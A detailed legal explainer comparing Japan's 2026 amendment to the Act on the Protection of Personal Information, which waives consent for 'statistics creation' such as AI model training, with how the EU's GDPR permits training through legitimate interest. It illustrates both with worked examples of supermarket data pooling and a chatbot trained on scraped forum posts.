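# Japan's 2026 consent exemption for AI training data compared with the EU's GDPR rules

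## The two laws and what Japan changed in 2026

Japan and the European Union each regulate personal data mainly through one general law. Japan's is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which dates from 2003. The EU's is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Both matter to developers of artificial intelligence, who train models on very large collections of text, images and records. These collections usually contain information about identifiable people, such as names on web pages, diagnoses in hospital files or purchases in a shop's database.

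In July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the APPI to let companies collect and share some of this material without the consent of the people it concerns. Two new provisions, Articles 30-2 and 31-3, waive consent for statistics creation (統計作成等), a new legal term for analysing a large body of data to produce information about its trends or properties rather than about individuals. Training an AI model can fall within that definition. This statistics exemption has conditions on publication, written agreement and later use. It does not apply yet. The main part of the amending Act takes effect by 16 July 2028.

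The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) is Japan's data protection regulator. *2026年度行政事業レビューシート* (2026), a PPC budget review sheet, describes the regulator's work as supervising businesses in Japan and abroad and monitoring public bodies. The PPC also writes the detailed rules under the Act. The EU has a separate data protection authority in each member state rather than a single regulator. These authorities can investigate and fine companies, and they agree common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

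One company can easily fall under both laws. The APPI covers foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan in connection with goods or services they provide there, as PwC Legal Japan explains in *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), and the GDPR has a similar reach outside the EU. Personal data can also flow from the EU to Japan without further safeguards, because the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision finding that Japan protects such data well enough. The PPC's overview of Japanese data protection policy, *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について* (2025), notes that companies receiving data under this decision must follow Supplementary Rules in addition to the APPI. When Japan amends the APPI, it changes part of what the Commission assessed.

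### Where each law begins

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, processing personal data is lawful only if at least one of six grounds applies. Processing means practically any operation on the data, including collection, storage and deletion. Thomas Helbing, in *Legal Bases for Processing (Article 6 GDPR)*, gives the traditional name for this model, a "prohibition subject to permission". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Lawful processing*, lists the grounds:

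- the consent of the individual
- performance of a contract
- compliance with a legal obligation
- protection of a person's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the legitimate interests of a company or organisation, unless the individual's interests or rights override them

None of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data ranks above the others. A company that scrapes web pages to train a model needs a ground for the scraping, the storage and the training, but it need not be consent. The usual candidate for AI training is legitimate interest, which requires the company to weigh its purpose against the effect on people, case by case.

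The APPI contains no such list. A company must specify its purpose for using personal information and tell people what it is, and may then generally collect and use the information without consent, as A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) explains. Publishing the purpose on a website is normally enough. Until the amendment takes effect, the same rules apply even to the facial measurements that recognition cameras extract, according to the PPC's slides *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2026). In *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, Tokyo lawyer Takashi Nakazaki writes that European lawyers generally begin with the legal ground for processing, while in Japan the questions that matter more are usually about the stated purpose, sharing and transfers abroad.

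The APPI requires consent in specific situations. The table lists the ones that matter most for training data, with the change the PPC's slides describe for each.

| Where the APPI requires consent | A typical case in AI development | What the statistics exemption changes |
|---|---|---|
| Use beyond the stated purpose (Article 18) | A retailer collected purchase records to deliver orders and now wants to pass them to a model developer | No consent if the retailer hands the records over for statistics creation |
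| Acquisition of sensitive data (Article 20(2)) | A developer scrapes web pages that mention people's illnesses or criminal records | No consent if the data are already public, or if the developer receives them from another organisation under the exemption |
| Third-party provision, meaning handing personal data to another organisation (Article 27(1)) | A hospital gives patient records to an AI company | No consent if the recipient uses the records only for statistics creation |

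Transfers abroad have a consent rule of their own.

The APPI already had exceptions to these consent requirements for academic research and, where consent was hard to obtain, for protecting life, health or property and for improving public health. It also has an opt-out scheme, under which a company that notifies the PPC may pass on some kinds of data until the person objects. Handing data to a contractor, who works only on the client's behalf, does not count as third-party provision.

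Before the reform, companies could already make statistics from their own records. Nakazaki cites existing PPC guidance under which a company need not list converting personal information into statistical data as a separate purpose. A supermarket chain could therefore study buying trends among its own customers without going back to them. But if two chains wanted to pool their records, or a hospital wanted to give data to a developer, Article 27(1) applied because the data passed from one organisation to another. One reason the PPC gave for the change was that businesses increasingly want to combine and analyse data held by several of them.

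### Why "Japan dropped consent" is misleading

Japan has not abolished consent and Europe does not insist on it, contrary to a common account of the reform. A report on apd.cat, *Japan will allow using personal data without consent for AI* (2026), put Japan in "a model of presumed consent".

Japanese law had no general consent requirement. The Diet removed consent at the points in the table for statistics creation and left it in place for other uses. A company that wants to buy another firm's customer records to score individuals or target advertisements still needs consent or a different exception. The exemption does not presume that people have agreed to the use of their data. It relies on restrictions on the companies instead of consent.

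On the European side, consent is one ground among six, and the EU never made it the only route to AI training. For sharing data, the older Japanese law was in one respect the stricter of the two. A&O Shearman notes that the APPI has no equivalent of legitimate interest for third-party provision. Before the reform, a European retailer that wanted to share purchase records with a model developer could try to show that its interest in doing so outweighed the effect on customers. A Japanese retailer in the same position had no such argument available and had to find a specific exception or ask every customer. (Sensitive data are harder on the European side, since the GDPR adds a further hurdle for them.)

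The two systems differ in who weighs the use of data against people's rights, and when. The PPC reasoned that statistical results that can no longer be linked to particular individuals, and the use of those results, carry little risk to people's rights. The Diet accepted this in advance for a whole class of uses, subject to conditions. Under the GDPR's legitimate interest basis, each company must make the argument for its own project, and a regulator or court may later reject it. It is harder to say whether the PPC's premise holds for AI models, which can retain pieces of their training data, than for a table of averages.

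Still, the alarm about the Japanese reform has a real basis. During the lower house debate on 12 May 2026, the government confirmed that the exemption can cover non-public medical histories that still carry the patient's name, as Watanabe (渡邉, 2026) reports in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a law-firm commentary on the Act. The Act does not make removing names a general condition for sharing data, although the word "statistics" might suggest that it does.

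### The government's reasons

The stated aim is domestic AI development. Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, said that using sensitive data without consent was important for developing Japanese models, according to Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines*. The Cabinet's Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan of 23 December 2025 had already called for an early bill on consent for AI development that qualifies as statistics creation. The PPC's *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), the policy paper on which the bill is based, reproduces that passage.

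Wider use of medical data was another motive besides AI. In a June 2025 plan quoted in the same paper, the Cabinet told the PPC to reconsider consent for analyses of medical data that yield only general results not linked to particular people. Hospitals and medical researchers therefore had a stake in the change, as did model developers.

### From review to statute

The reform came from a routine review. A 2020 amendment requires the government to re-examine the APPI every three years, and the PPC began this round in November 2023. It published interim findings in June 2024 and a fuller statement of its views in March 2025. On 9 January 2026 it issued its policy for the new amendment under four headings: proper use of data, rules that match risk, prevention of misuse, and enforcement.

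The Cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026 and sent it to the Diet. Some reports, including apd.cat's of 9 April, wrongly treated this as enactment, although MLex's *Japan cabinet approves bill to amend personal data law for parliament submission* (2026) had described it correctly on the day of the approval.

The lower house passed the bill on 26 May. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party and Japan Innovation Party and the opposition Democratic Party for the People voted for it, while the Centrist Reform Alliance and Sanseito voted against, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law*. Debate in the upper house centered on sensitive data, which the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and a smaller group, Okinawa no Kaze, proposed removing from the exemption. The committee rejected the proposal on 8 July, and the full chamber enacted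 the bill two days later. The Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists voted against it, arguing that the revision might still disadvantage the public, according to an agency report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

A committee in each house attached a fourteen-point resolution. The resolutions are not legally binding, but they indicate what legislators expect of the PPC's rules, and both mention the GDPR by name. The lower house committee asked for attention to consistency with the GDPR and other foreign laws to avoid excessively chilling AI research and business, and it warned against interpreting "statistics creation" too narrowly. The upper house committee dropped that warning and asked for the term to be interpreted properly in light of the GDPR and other foreign laws, adding the protection of individuals' rights as a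 reason. Watanabe, who compares the two texts, expects the upper house version to influence the rules more.

The government promulgated the law on 17 July 2026 as Act No. 56 of 2026. Some penalty provisions start on 17 January 2027. The main part, including the statistics exemption, starts within two years of promulgation, on a date the Cabinet has yet to choose. Watanabe puts the last possible day at 16 July 2028 and A&O Shearman at 17 July. The earlier date fits the wording better, since the Act counts the day of promulgation as the first day of the period.

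Much of the detail is still undecided, including which kinds of analysis will qualify. The PPC began work on it in August 2026 with *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026), a draft outline of the matters that Cabinet orders and PPC rules must settle.

### The rest of the Act

The exemption is part of a larger package that also loosens consent requirements in a few other places. For example, a hotel-booking site will be able to pass a guest's name to the hotel without separate consent, because the guest clearly expects it. The exception for academic research will expressly cover hospitals and clinics.

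Elsewhere the Act is stricter than the old law. When companies need consent from children under 16 or must give them notice, they must in principle deal with a parent or other legal representative. People of any age gain wider rights to stop the use of their facial-recognition data, and companies may no longer share that data under the opt-out scheme. The Act also directly bars contractors from using a client's data beyond the job, so a cloud provider that trains its own general model on that data is itself breaking the law. For the first time, the PPC can impose a monetary sanction directly. This surcharge (課徴金) equals what the violator gained and applies to serious violations that affect more than 1,000 people, including misuse of data under the statistics exemption.

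The surcharge is narrower than in earlier drafts of the reform. Digital Watch reported that business and technology groups had opposed the PPC's plans, and that the final bill left out fines for large data leaks caused by poor security. The PPC also put off a scheme that would have let consumer organisations sue on behalf of the people affected. According to Watanabe, the government defended the surcharge in the Diet as a "small start" and promised to re-examine its level and scope at the next three-year review.

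## Statistics creation: what Japan's exemption allows

The statistics exemption rests on a definition in the new Article 2(13) of the APPI. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (渡邉, 越田, 2026) explain its wording in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, a law firm's analysis of the bill and generative AI. The company must take a large body of data, extract information about its elements, and classify, compare or otherwise analyse that information. The result must be about the data's trends or properties rather than about individuals. The activity must also be one that PPC rules specify as posing little risk to people's rights and interests.

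### The elements of the definition

The Act sets no minimum size for the dataset. In Watanabe's examples, an analysis of buying trends among 100,000 people qualifies, but a judgment of one person's creditworthiness does not. Size will rarely be a problem for model developers, who work with millions of records, but it might be for a clinic studying forty patients with a rare disease.

The company must then extract information from the data and analyse it. In purchase records, that information could be the product, the price, the date and the customer's age band. In text, it is the words and their order, and training a language model consists largely of computing how words follow one another across the whole collection. Reselling records unchanged involves no analysis, so it is outside the definition however large the collection.

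The analysis has to produce information about trends or properties of the whole, such as a finding that sales of cold medicine rise two weeks after the first frost. A company could use the same records to infer that a particular customer probably has asthma, but that inference would not qualify.

The exclusion of information about individuals is the strictest of these limits. The Japanese phrase, 個人に関する情報, covers both "personal information", the APPI's term for information that identifies someone, and records about a person whom the data alone do not identify, such as a browsing history attached to a cookie. A company therefore cannot turn a list of customer scores into statistics by replacing the names with random codes. Even a table of totals can fail to qualify if it is too detailed. If a company breaks sales down by municipality, age, sex, product and month, some cells will describe one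 or two buyers, whom a neighbour may be able to identify. In an earlier newsletter on data-pooling services, Watanabe recommends setting a minimum number of people per cell and merging or withholding the cells below it.

Only activities that the PPC's rules specify as low-risk count as statistics creation, so no activity qualifies until the PPC writes those rules. Watanabe's examples of what should fail this test include analyses meant for discrimination, for selecting individuals or for sales approaches.

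### Identified data in, general results out

These limits all apply to what the company produces, so the data going in can still contain names. Watanabe reports that the government did not require companies to process the data first because a uniform duty to remove names would be a heavy burden on organisations such as hospitals. A hospital can easily delete names from a table with labelled columns, but much of its data is free text.

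Japanese companies could already share data without consent after converting them into anonymised information, a legal category with its own processing standards. Watanabe and colleagues point out that the conversion costs money and discards detail. A model might have learned from that detail.

Deleting names was never enough by itself to let a company share personal data without consent. A retailer that removes names from its purchase records usually still has the originals in its customer database and can match the two. Under what the PPC calls the provider standard (提供元基準), the stripped records therefore remain personal data for the retailer, which needs consent or an exception to share them even if the recipient could not identify any customer.

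### Collecting public data and sharing private data

Article 30-2(1) lets a company collect sensitive data without consent if the data are already public. Collecting other personal information from the web already needed no consent. The PPC secretariat's draft paper of 1 October on the implementing rules, *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方(案)について②* (2026), gives web scraping as the typical method. A crawler that downloads billions of pages will pick up blogs about cancer treatment, news reports of convictions and posts about religious belief, and no developer could ask everyone concerned for consent.

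The data must be public when they are collected. A diagnosis that someone has put in a public profile qualifies, but an identical entry taken from a closed database does not. Watanabe and colleagues think a post that its writer deleted before the crawler reached it probably doesn't qualify either.

Article 30-2(5) covers data sharing and is not limited to public data. It applies to hospital files, bank transactions and a shop's purchase history, whatever purpose the provider originally stated. The recipient can be a business or a public body, and sharing with recipients abroad requires additional safeguards.

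Article 31-3 extends the sharing arrangement to what the APPI calls personally referable information, such as cookie identifiers and browsing histories. Ordinarily, a company that shares such data must check that people have consented if it expects the recipient to link the data to identified individuals. Under the exemption, an advertising network could supply browsing logs to a model developer on much the same conditions that apply to a hospital.

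Of these provisions, the ones on sharing affect people more, because someone who wants to keep an illness out of a training set can avoid writing about it online but cannot easily avoid telling a doctor.

### The conditions

A company can use the exemption only if it handles the data solely to create statistics. When it collects public data, its purpose can also be to pass them on to someone else for statistics creation. A developer that wants customer records both to train a model and to find sales leads cannot use the exemption, even for the training.

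Handling the data must also be necessary for that purpose. This is the main limit on the input data, and its meaning is still unsettled. In the PPC secretariat's diagram of the sharing route, the data that a provider may not share poses a high risk to the person, is not needed for the statistics, and is not technically difficult to delete. It is unclear from the diagram whether one of these features is enough to bar sharing. The government's answer in the Diet suggests reading them together, since it said that carelessly providing names that are clearly unnecessary and easy to remove would be illegal. On that reading, a company must remove the name column from a spreadsheet but may leave names in free text where its software cannot reliably find them.

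Watanabe and colleagues argue that the word "necessary" does not permit developers to seek out sensitive data when scraping. They advise developers to filter out as much of it as is feasible and rely on the exemption for the rest. Images are harder to filter than text because a photograph may show a disability or a religious ceremony without any words a filter could detect.

Before collecting or sharing the data, the company must publish its name, the statistics or model it intends to make, and anything else the PPC's rules require. When two organisations share data, each must publish both names. Organisations do not have to notify the people in the data individually.

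The duty to publish lasts as long as the company handles the data or processed copies. A developer that finishes training but keeps the training set must therefore keep the notice up. If the planned analysis changes, the company must publish the change in advance. For shared data, both the provider and the recipient must do so, which means the recipient cannot redefine the project alone. The company can publish changes to its name and similar formalities promptly afterwards.

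Sharing also requires a written or electronic agreement. By law, the agreement need only make clear that the provider is handing over the data under Article 30-2(5). Watanabe advises companies to also specify the data fields, the permitted processing and the security measures, because the recipient will have to comply with legal limits on all three.

After that, the recipient may use the data only as far as the published analysis requires. This is stricter than the ordinary APPI rule, which lets a company change its purpose to a reasonably related one. A research department that obtained records for pre-training cannot share them with the sales department. A new model generation can raise the same problem. Watanabe and colleagues think that a developer will probably need a new notice, or a different legal basis, if the new model differs greatly in purpose, market or type of output.

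The recipient may not pass the data on, except in narrow cases such as a legal obligation. A company that scraped public sensitive data may share them once with a developer if it announced that purpose, but the developer cannot share them again. The recipient can use contractors, such as a cloud provider, but must supervise them. Licensing a trained model to customers could amount to passing on the data, depending on what the model has retained.

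The APPI's usual duties on security and on supervising staff and contractors also apply. People can still complain and can make requests under Article 35 to stop the use of their data or have it deleted, but the Act gives them no general right to block statistics creation.

### The PPC's draft rules

The 53-page October paper also covers contractors and data leaks, but gives no date for the rules to take effect. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, a trade-press report, notes that the secretariat presented each proposal to the PPC's commissioners as a question and invited additions in several places.

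On qualifying activities, the secretariat describes statistics creation as making AI models or statistical information that no longer correspond to particular individuals, within an organisation that has suitable safeguards. It lists four:

- preventing use for other purposes
- preventing unlawful third-party provision
- keeping the data secure, including preventing anyone from restoring the original data
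- deleting data that are no longer needed

The secretariat places these safeguards under the definition in Article 2(13), in addition to the separate duties in Article 30-2. If the final rules keep this approach, a developer with no procedure for deleting training data would seem to fall outside the definition and lose the exemption, which is a heavier consequence than it would face for breaching a security duty. The approach also makes inspection easier for the PPC, because an official can check a deletion log more easily than judge whether a model with billions of parameters describes trends or people.

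Under the disclosure proposal, each sharing arrangement would have its own web page that names both parties and is open to search engines, according to Rijo. A general sentence in a privacy policy about sharing data with partners would not be enough. A journalist could then search for a hospital's name and find every developer that receives its records. Patients could do the same, but probably only those who already suspect something would search.

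Both Diet committees evidently saw this weakness. The lower house committee asked the PPC to track the disclosures and publish information itself. The upper house committee went further and asked it to monitor disclosures, including those of foreign companies, and to demand reports where appropriate. Watanabe reports that the government also told the Diet it would use the number of published notices as one indicator of how the exemption works in practice.

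Developers may regard their data sources as trade secrets, so it matters to them how much detail a notice must contain. In May, Watanabe and colleagues contrasted a notice that mentions only pre-training a language model with one that gives the amount of Japanese text and the abilities the developer hopes to improve. Outsiders would learn far more from the second notice, but it would also limit the developer more, since later use must stay within the published description.

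On contracts, the secretariat recommends that the provider confirm and record what the recipient will make, which data fields it needs and what safeguards it has. Providers have good reason to follow this advice, because the government said in the Diet that a provider who simply accepts a dishonest recipient's account could face the new surcharge.

The PPC will explain "necessary" in guidelines and published answers to questions, while binding rules will cover the qualifying activities and the disclosures. The government has repeatedly said that rules and guidelines should encourage companies to delete names, replace them with codes or use other privacy-enhancing techniques before they share data or train on them. How much the exemption differs in practice from the older anonymisation route will depend a good deal on how firmly the PPC pushes companies to use these techniques.

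### Which kinds of AI development qualify

Pre-training is the easiest case. A developer runs an enormous collection of text through a model so that it learns grammar, general facts and the usual patterns of language. Watanabe and colleagues think it likely that this counts as statistics creation, because the developer is not trying to produce information about anyone in particular. (A model may still reproduce details about people in its training data, which complicates the point.)

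Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, may or may not qualify for the exemption. Teaching a model the general vocabulary of radiology or tax law can qualify. Training an assistant on one person's emails and purchases so that it imitates or anticipates that person cannot, because the data describe one person and the result reflects that person's habits. The same distinction applies to training on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers. Using anonymous ratings of general quality can qualify, but learning what one particular user likes probably does not.

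Retrieval from a database of personal data is outside the exemption. When a user asks a question, software looks up records and gives them to the model with the question. For example, a call-centre assistant might fetch a caller's order history. The model learns no trend from the lookup, and the answer is about the caller. The company may well be allowed to do this with its own records under its stated purpose, but it cannot use the exemption to obtain another company's records for the lookup.

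Watanabe treats AI that scores individual job applicants as outside the exemption in principle. That is clearly right for the scoring itself, because a score of 72 for a named applicant is information about that applicant. But training the model, taken alone, could satisfy the wording on trends. If a developer trains it on the files of 300,000 past applicants, the model contains general relationships between qualifications, experience and hiring decisions, and the past applicants never receive a score.

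A health-risk model trained on many patients' records can capture how age, blood pressure and smoking relate to strokes across the group. When a doctor enters a new patient's details, the model estimates that patient's stroke risk. Watanabe says that systems that show people their own health risks need careful examination, and that companies must assess each stage of development and each output separately.

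There is a reasonable argument that training should qualify for the exemption even if the model is later used on individuals. The government wanted the exemption partly for medical AI, much of which is useful because doctors apply it to individual patients. If such use disqualified the training, little of that work would benefit. Also, past patients' records are used only to train the model, while a new patient's data come from a separate source and need their own justification.

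The opposing argument relies on the requirement of little risk. A developer that trains a hiring model knows that employers will use it to select people, and Watanabe lists selection among the purposes that fail. The past applicants might also object to helping build a tool that could later reject people like them. The definition would allow the PPC to accept medical models and exclude hiring models by writing the intended use into its rules. Until the PPC decides, a developer of either kind of model cannot safely assume that the exemption covers its training data.

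### Three retailers and a model developer

A hypothetical example shows how the conditions work together. Three supermarket chains hold 600,000, 400,000 and 200,000 purchase records. They want a developer to train one model on all 1.2 million to forecast weekly demand by product category and prefecture. Asking every customer for consent would be slow, and those who replied might shop differently from those who didn't.

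| Condition | What the retailers and the developer do |
|---|---|
| Large body of data, analysed for trends | The developer trains the model on all 1.2 million records |
| Output not about individuals | The model forecasts totals for prefectures, and the developer merges categories with very few buyers |
| Little risk under PPC rules | They check the final rules, though a demand forecast looks like an easy case |
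| Sole purpose | The developer uses the records only for the forecasting model, and the retailers drop a plan to have it compile a mailing list |
| Necessary data | The retailers delete names, street addresses and telephone numbers but keep dates, products, prices and prefectures |
| Publication | Each retailer and the developer publish both their names and the planned model before the transfer, and the developer keeps its notices up while it holds the records |
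| Written agreement | Each retailer signs an agreement with the developer stating that it is sharing data under Article 30-2(5) |
| Use only as published | The developer keeps the records out of its advertising products |
| No passing on | Each retailer sends its records straight to the developer, which gives them to nobody else |
| Security | The developer limits access, supervises its cloud provider and deletes the records when it no longer needs them |

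Each chain has to send its records directly to the developer for the exemption to cover the transfer. Pooling the records at the largest chain first would be simpler, but that chain could not use the exemption again to pass on data it had received under it. The developer may give all three chains the forecasts, but it may not let one chain see another's customer records.

It is unclear whether the developer may link the records of people who shop at all three chains, for example to learn how households divide their spending. Watanabe counts linking records person by person among the practices that are unlikely to be acceptable even under the new law, which is cautious and sensible advice while the rules are unfinished. But the Act restricts what the developer finally produces, and Article 30-2 expressly regulates processed copies that are still information about living individuals, so the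 drafters seem to have expected some intermediate work on individual records. If the linked records never leave the developer and only general spending patterns come out, the wording does not clearly forbid linking. A complete ban would also undercut the reform's aim of making analysis across companies easier.

Now suppose the chains want to use the same 1.2 million records to give each customer a score from 0 to 100, showing how likely that person is to switch to a competitor. The security measures and written agreements can stay the same.

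A score for a customer is information about an individual, so producing it is not statistics creation. The developer's purpose is therefore no longer wholly statistics creation, and Article 30-2(5) does not apply. Under the ordinary rule, the chains need each customer's consent or another exception before they share the records. Publishing an accurate notice about the scores would not change this, nor would replacing names with loyalty-card numbers.

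Who broke which rule depends on when the scores were planned. If the chains planned them from the start, sharing the records was unlawful. If the chains shared the records for forecasts and the developer later produced scores on its own initiative, the sharing may have been lawful, but the developer breached Article 30-2(9) by going beyond the published use. The surcharge is possible in both cases.

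A chain could also take a trend from the forecasting project, for instance that young families in one prefecture are changing shops, and use its own customer list to decide who gets a voucher. The pooled records would have produced only the trend. The chain's use of its customer list would have to fit the purpose it had stated to its customers, and the exemption neither permits nor forbids that use.

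### The exemption or ordinary outsourcing

The retailers could also hire the developer as a contractor without needing their customers' consent. Each retailer would remain in charge of its own data, decide how the developer handles them and supervise the work. It would not have to publish the developer's name.

In its official answers to questions from businesses, the PPC warns contractors against mixing data from different clients without distinguishing between them. A contractor may combine several clients' data into one set of statistics to enlarge the sample, but may not match the data person by person. Watanabe describes the safe method as calculating each client's totals separately and adding them together at the end. This works well for a market report but poorly for a model that learns from individual purchases across all three chains.

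Under the exemption, the developer becomes an independent recipient with its own legal duties. The retailers no longer have to supervise it as they would a contractor, but they take on the public notices and the agreement. They also lose some flexibility, since no party can change the project without publishing the change. Watanabe describes this as shifting the burden and doubts that companies should automatically switch to the exemption once the Act takes effect. Drafting notices for dozens of data providers could easily cost more than supervising one contractor, although an industry association could supply them all with the same templates.

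Outsourcing has a further advantage over the exemption when the data are sensitive and the provider already holds them lawfully. The APPI adds no special condition for giving such data to a contractor, whereas the PPC may expect more detailed notices and agreements under the exemption. Watanabe advises asking first whether outsourcing would be enough. It usually would be for a single supermarket chain that wants a forecast from its own records.

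## Legitimate interest: how the GDPR allows training without consent

A European company that wants to train a model on personal data without asking for consent usually relies on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, either its own or someone else's. It must also need the data for that purpose and show that people's rights do not outweigh the interest. If it fails any of these conditions, it cannot train on the data without another legal basis.

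Consent is rarely practical for data from the web. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) point out that people do not consent to scraping by posting on an open web page, even if the site has no robots.txt file, where site operators list the pages that crawlers should leave alone.

The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. The draft builds on its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's regulator had requested because national authorities had no common position on AI models. France's regulator, the CNIL, added practical guidance on legitimate interest and scraping on 19 June 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system*. Courts are free to disagree with all of these documents.

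### A lawful and specific interest

An interest is the wider benefit a company seeks, as distinct from the purpose of a particular operation. For example, a marketplace might train a model for the purpose of detecting fake listings, with a wider interest in reducing fraud. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB treats an interest as legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Its examples are developing a conversational assistant for users, developing a system to detect fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an information system.

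Making money can be a legitimate interest. The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the current English version of its guidance, cites a 2024 judgment of the EU Court of Justice on this point. An interest does not qualify if the company could not legally deploy the planned system, or if the system is unrelated to the company's activities.

Most developers can meet this condition easily. Even the developer of a general-purpose model, who cannot list its future uses, may describe the aim in broad terms, for instance by saying whether it is commercial or scientific, and whether the model is for internal use or for customers. But the CNIL gives a precisely defined interest more weight in the balancing test, and it cites "providing new services to its users" as an example of an interest too broad to count for much.

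The statistics exemption has no equivalent condition, so a Japanese developer does not have to show that its model would benefit anyone.

### Necessity

The company must then show that the personal data would help it reach its aim and that it has no less intrusive way of doing so. If it could build an equally effective model without personal data, the EDPB considers the personal data unnecessary. The EDPB also expects regulators to consider whether the amount of data is proportionate to the aim.

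The company should consider whether it could use synthetic (artificially generated) data instead, or remove names before training. An alternative counts against the company only if it is reasonably available and just as effective. Developers of large language models can therefore argue that a smaller or synthetic dataset would produce a worse model, and a regulator may find this hard to disprove.

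The scraping guidelines are somewhat stricter in tone. In them, the EDPB writes that using narrower collection criteria instead of scraping much of the internet may be crucial for meeting the necessity condition, though it accepts that the GDPR does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. The necessity condition is therefore more useful for checking particular categories of data than the overall size of a training set. A regulator can reasonably ask why a coding assistant needs bank transactions, but has no obvious way to decide whether a model needs two billion web pages or three billion.

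Japan's exemption also limits companies to necessary data, but does not impose a general duty to remove names. The CNIL expects a French developer to check whether it needs to keep the data in identifiable form.

### The balance and what people expect

In the balancing test, the company weighs the benefits of its project against the effects on people. The CNIL counts benefits to users and the public as well as to the company. A speech-recognition system that helps disabled people fill in official forms has a stronger case than a purely commercial product, and a model for fighting online property fraud benefits buyers as well as the firm that sells the model.

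The company must weigh its interest in training against how private the data are, how many people they concern and whether children are among them. Location and financial data weigh heavily even though the GDPR does not class them as special categories. Data in those categories, such as health records, need a separate exception under Article 9. The EDPB also considers the risk that people will censor themselves online if they feel companies are watching everything they write.

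Some of the relevant harms occur only after training, such as when a model reproduces personal details or someone uses it to make deepfakes. The CNIL wants developers to consider these risks from the design stage. One of its examples is an open-source image classifier that someone later uses to sort people by sexual orientation, a use that the people in the training photographs could not have expected.

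People's reasonable expectations often decide whether a company can rely on legitimate interest. Under recital 47 of the GDPR, people's interests may override the company's if they could not reasonably expect the further use of their data. In one EDPB example, users of a content-sharing platform can expect AI developers to collect their posts because anyone can see the posts, the operator does not prohibit scraping and it warns users that scraping may happen. In another, users cannot expect this because the operator blocks crawlers and promises not to allow AI training.

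The CNIL also gives examples of companies that hold their own users' data. An online coaching platform needs consent to fine-tune a chatbot on clients' conversations with their coaches, because clients expect those conversations to stay confidential. A shop can generally rely on legitimate interest to improve error detection at its self-service checkouts if it keeps the recordings in a form that limits identification, informs customers and lets them object easily.

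The EDPB stresses in both documents that a privacy policy alone does not create a reasonable expectation. Otherwise a company could make almost any use of data lawful by announcing it. A weakness of this approach is that it would protect people less as scraping becomes more common, because those who learn that AI companies scrape most of the public web may come to expect it. The EDPB responds that being aware of scraping in general does not mean expecting it for every kind of data, purpose and company.

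### Safeguards that can tip the balance

If people's interests outweigh the company's, the company can change the project and compare the interests again. The EDPB calls these changes mitigating measures, and they count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Ordinary data security, for example, does not count.

Obeying robots.txt files may be turning into a minimum standard for developers that scrape data. In 2024 the EDPB listed it among the extra measures for scraping. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB treats excluding sites that clearly oppose scraping as part of data minimisation, the general duty to collect only what is necessary. The CNIL likewise considers that scraping cannot be within people's reasonable expectations if the developer ignores such objections.

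These signals also have limits. A heading in the CNIL's *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026), a study of ways to oppose scraping, describes the methods as fallible and unsuited to personal data. One reason is that the site operator decides what goes into robots.txt, so a person named in someone else's post has no say.

Developers can also leave out sources where the risk to people is high, such as sites used mainly by children or publications that could expose someone to abuse. During collection, software can recognise and remove data with a fixed format, such as telephone and social security numbers. Names are harder to detect, but a developer can replace those it finds with placeholders or invented names. The EDPB thinks this is especially suitable for language models, because the real name often adds nothing useful. Replacing names does not make the text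 anonymous, since a post about the only vet in a small village still identifies the vet.

Other measures reduce memorisation, which is when a model retains pieces of its training data that can later be extracted. For example, the CNIL recommends deleting duplicates and rare records, and filtering the model's output.

The most important safeguard for individuals is an opt-out before training. The EDPB suggests letting people refuse without giving reasons, and leaving a reasonable period between collecting the data and using it. Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL specifies how long that period should be. For users of an online service, the CNIL recommends a simple checkbox, and they must be able to refuse without losing any part of the service.

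Opt-outs work less well for scraping. A developer can keep a list of people who do not want their data collected, but needs identifying details to recognise them. Someone who wanted to stay out of every training set would also have to find out about each developer and contact it separately.

### A chatbot trained on forum posts

Suppose a company plans to build a chatbot that answers questions about home repair, and to train it on 30 million posts from public forums.

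In a careless version of the project, the crawler follows every link. It collects threads about debt and divorce as well as plumbing, ignores robots.txt files, and uses a member's login to reach closed sections. The company keeps usernames and the phone numbers that some tradespeople put under their posts. Its privacy policy gives the purpose as "new services". The company offers no opt-out and does not test whether the model repeats posts word for word.

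Building a repair assistant can be a legitimate interest, but the company has not stated it clearly. The assistant does not need divorce threads or telephone numbers, so much of the collection is unnecessary. The balancing test also weighs against the company, because people who wrote in a closed section did not expect an outside company to read their posts, and nothing limits the effects on them. The project resembles the CNIL's example of an image generator trained on indiscriminately scraped pictures. The regulator thinks legitimate interest is unlikely to justify that training.

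In a more careful version, the company names the chatbot in its notice and restricts the crawler to the repair sections of twelve forums. Anyone can read these sections, and the operators do not object to crawlers. Software removes usernames and contact details and replaces names within posts. The company publishes the list of forums and waits three months before training. During that time, writers can have a post deleted by sending a link to it, without giving a reason. The company also removes duplicates, tests whether the model reproduces posts, and filters personal details out of the chatbot's answers.

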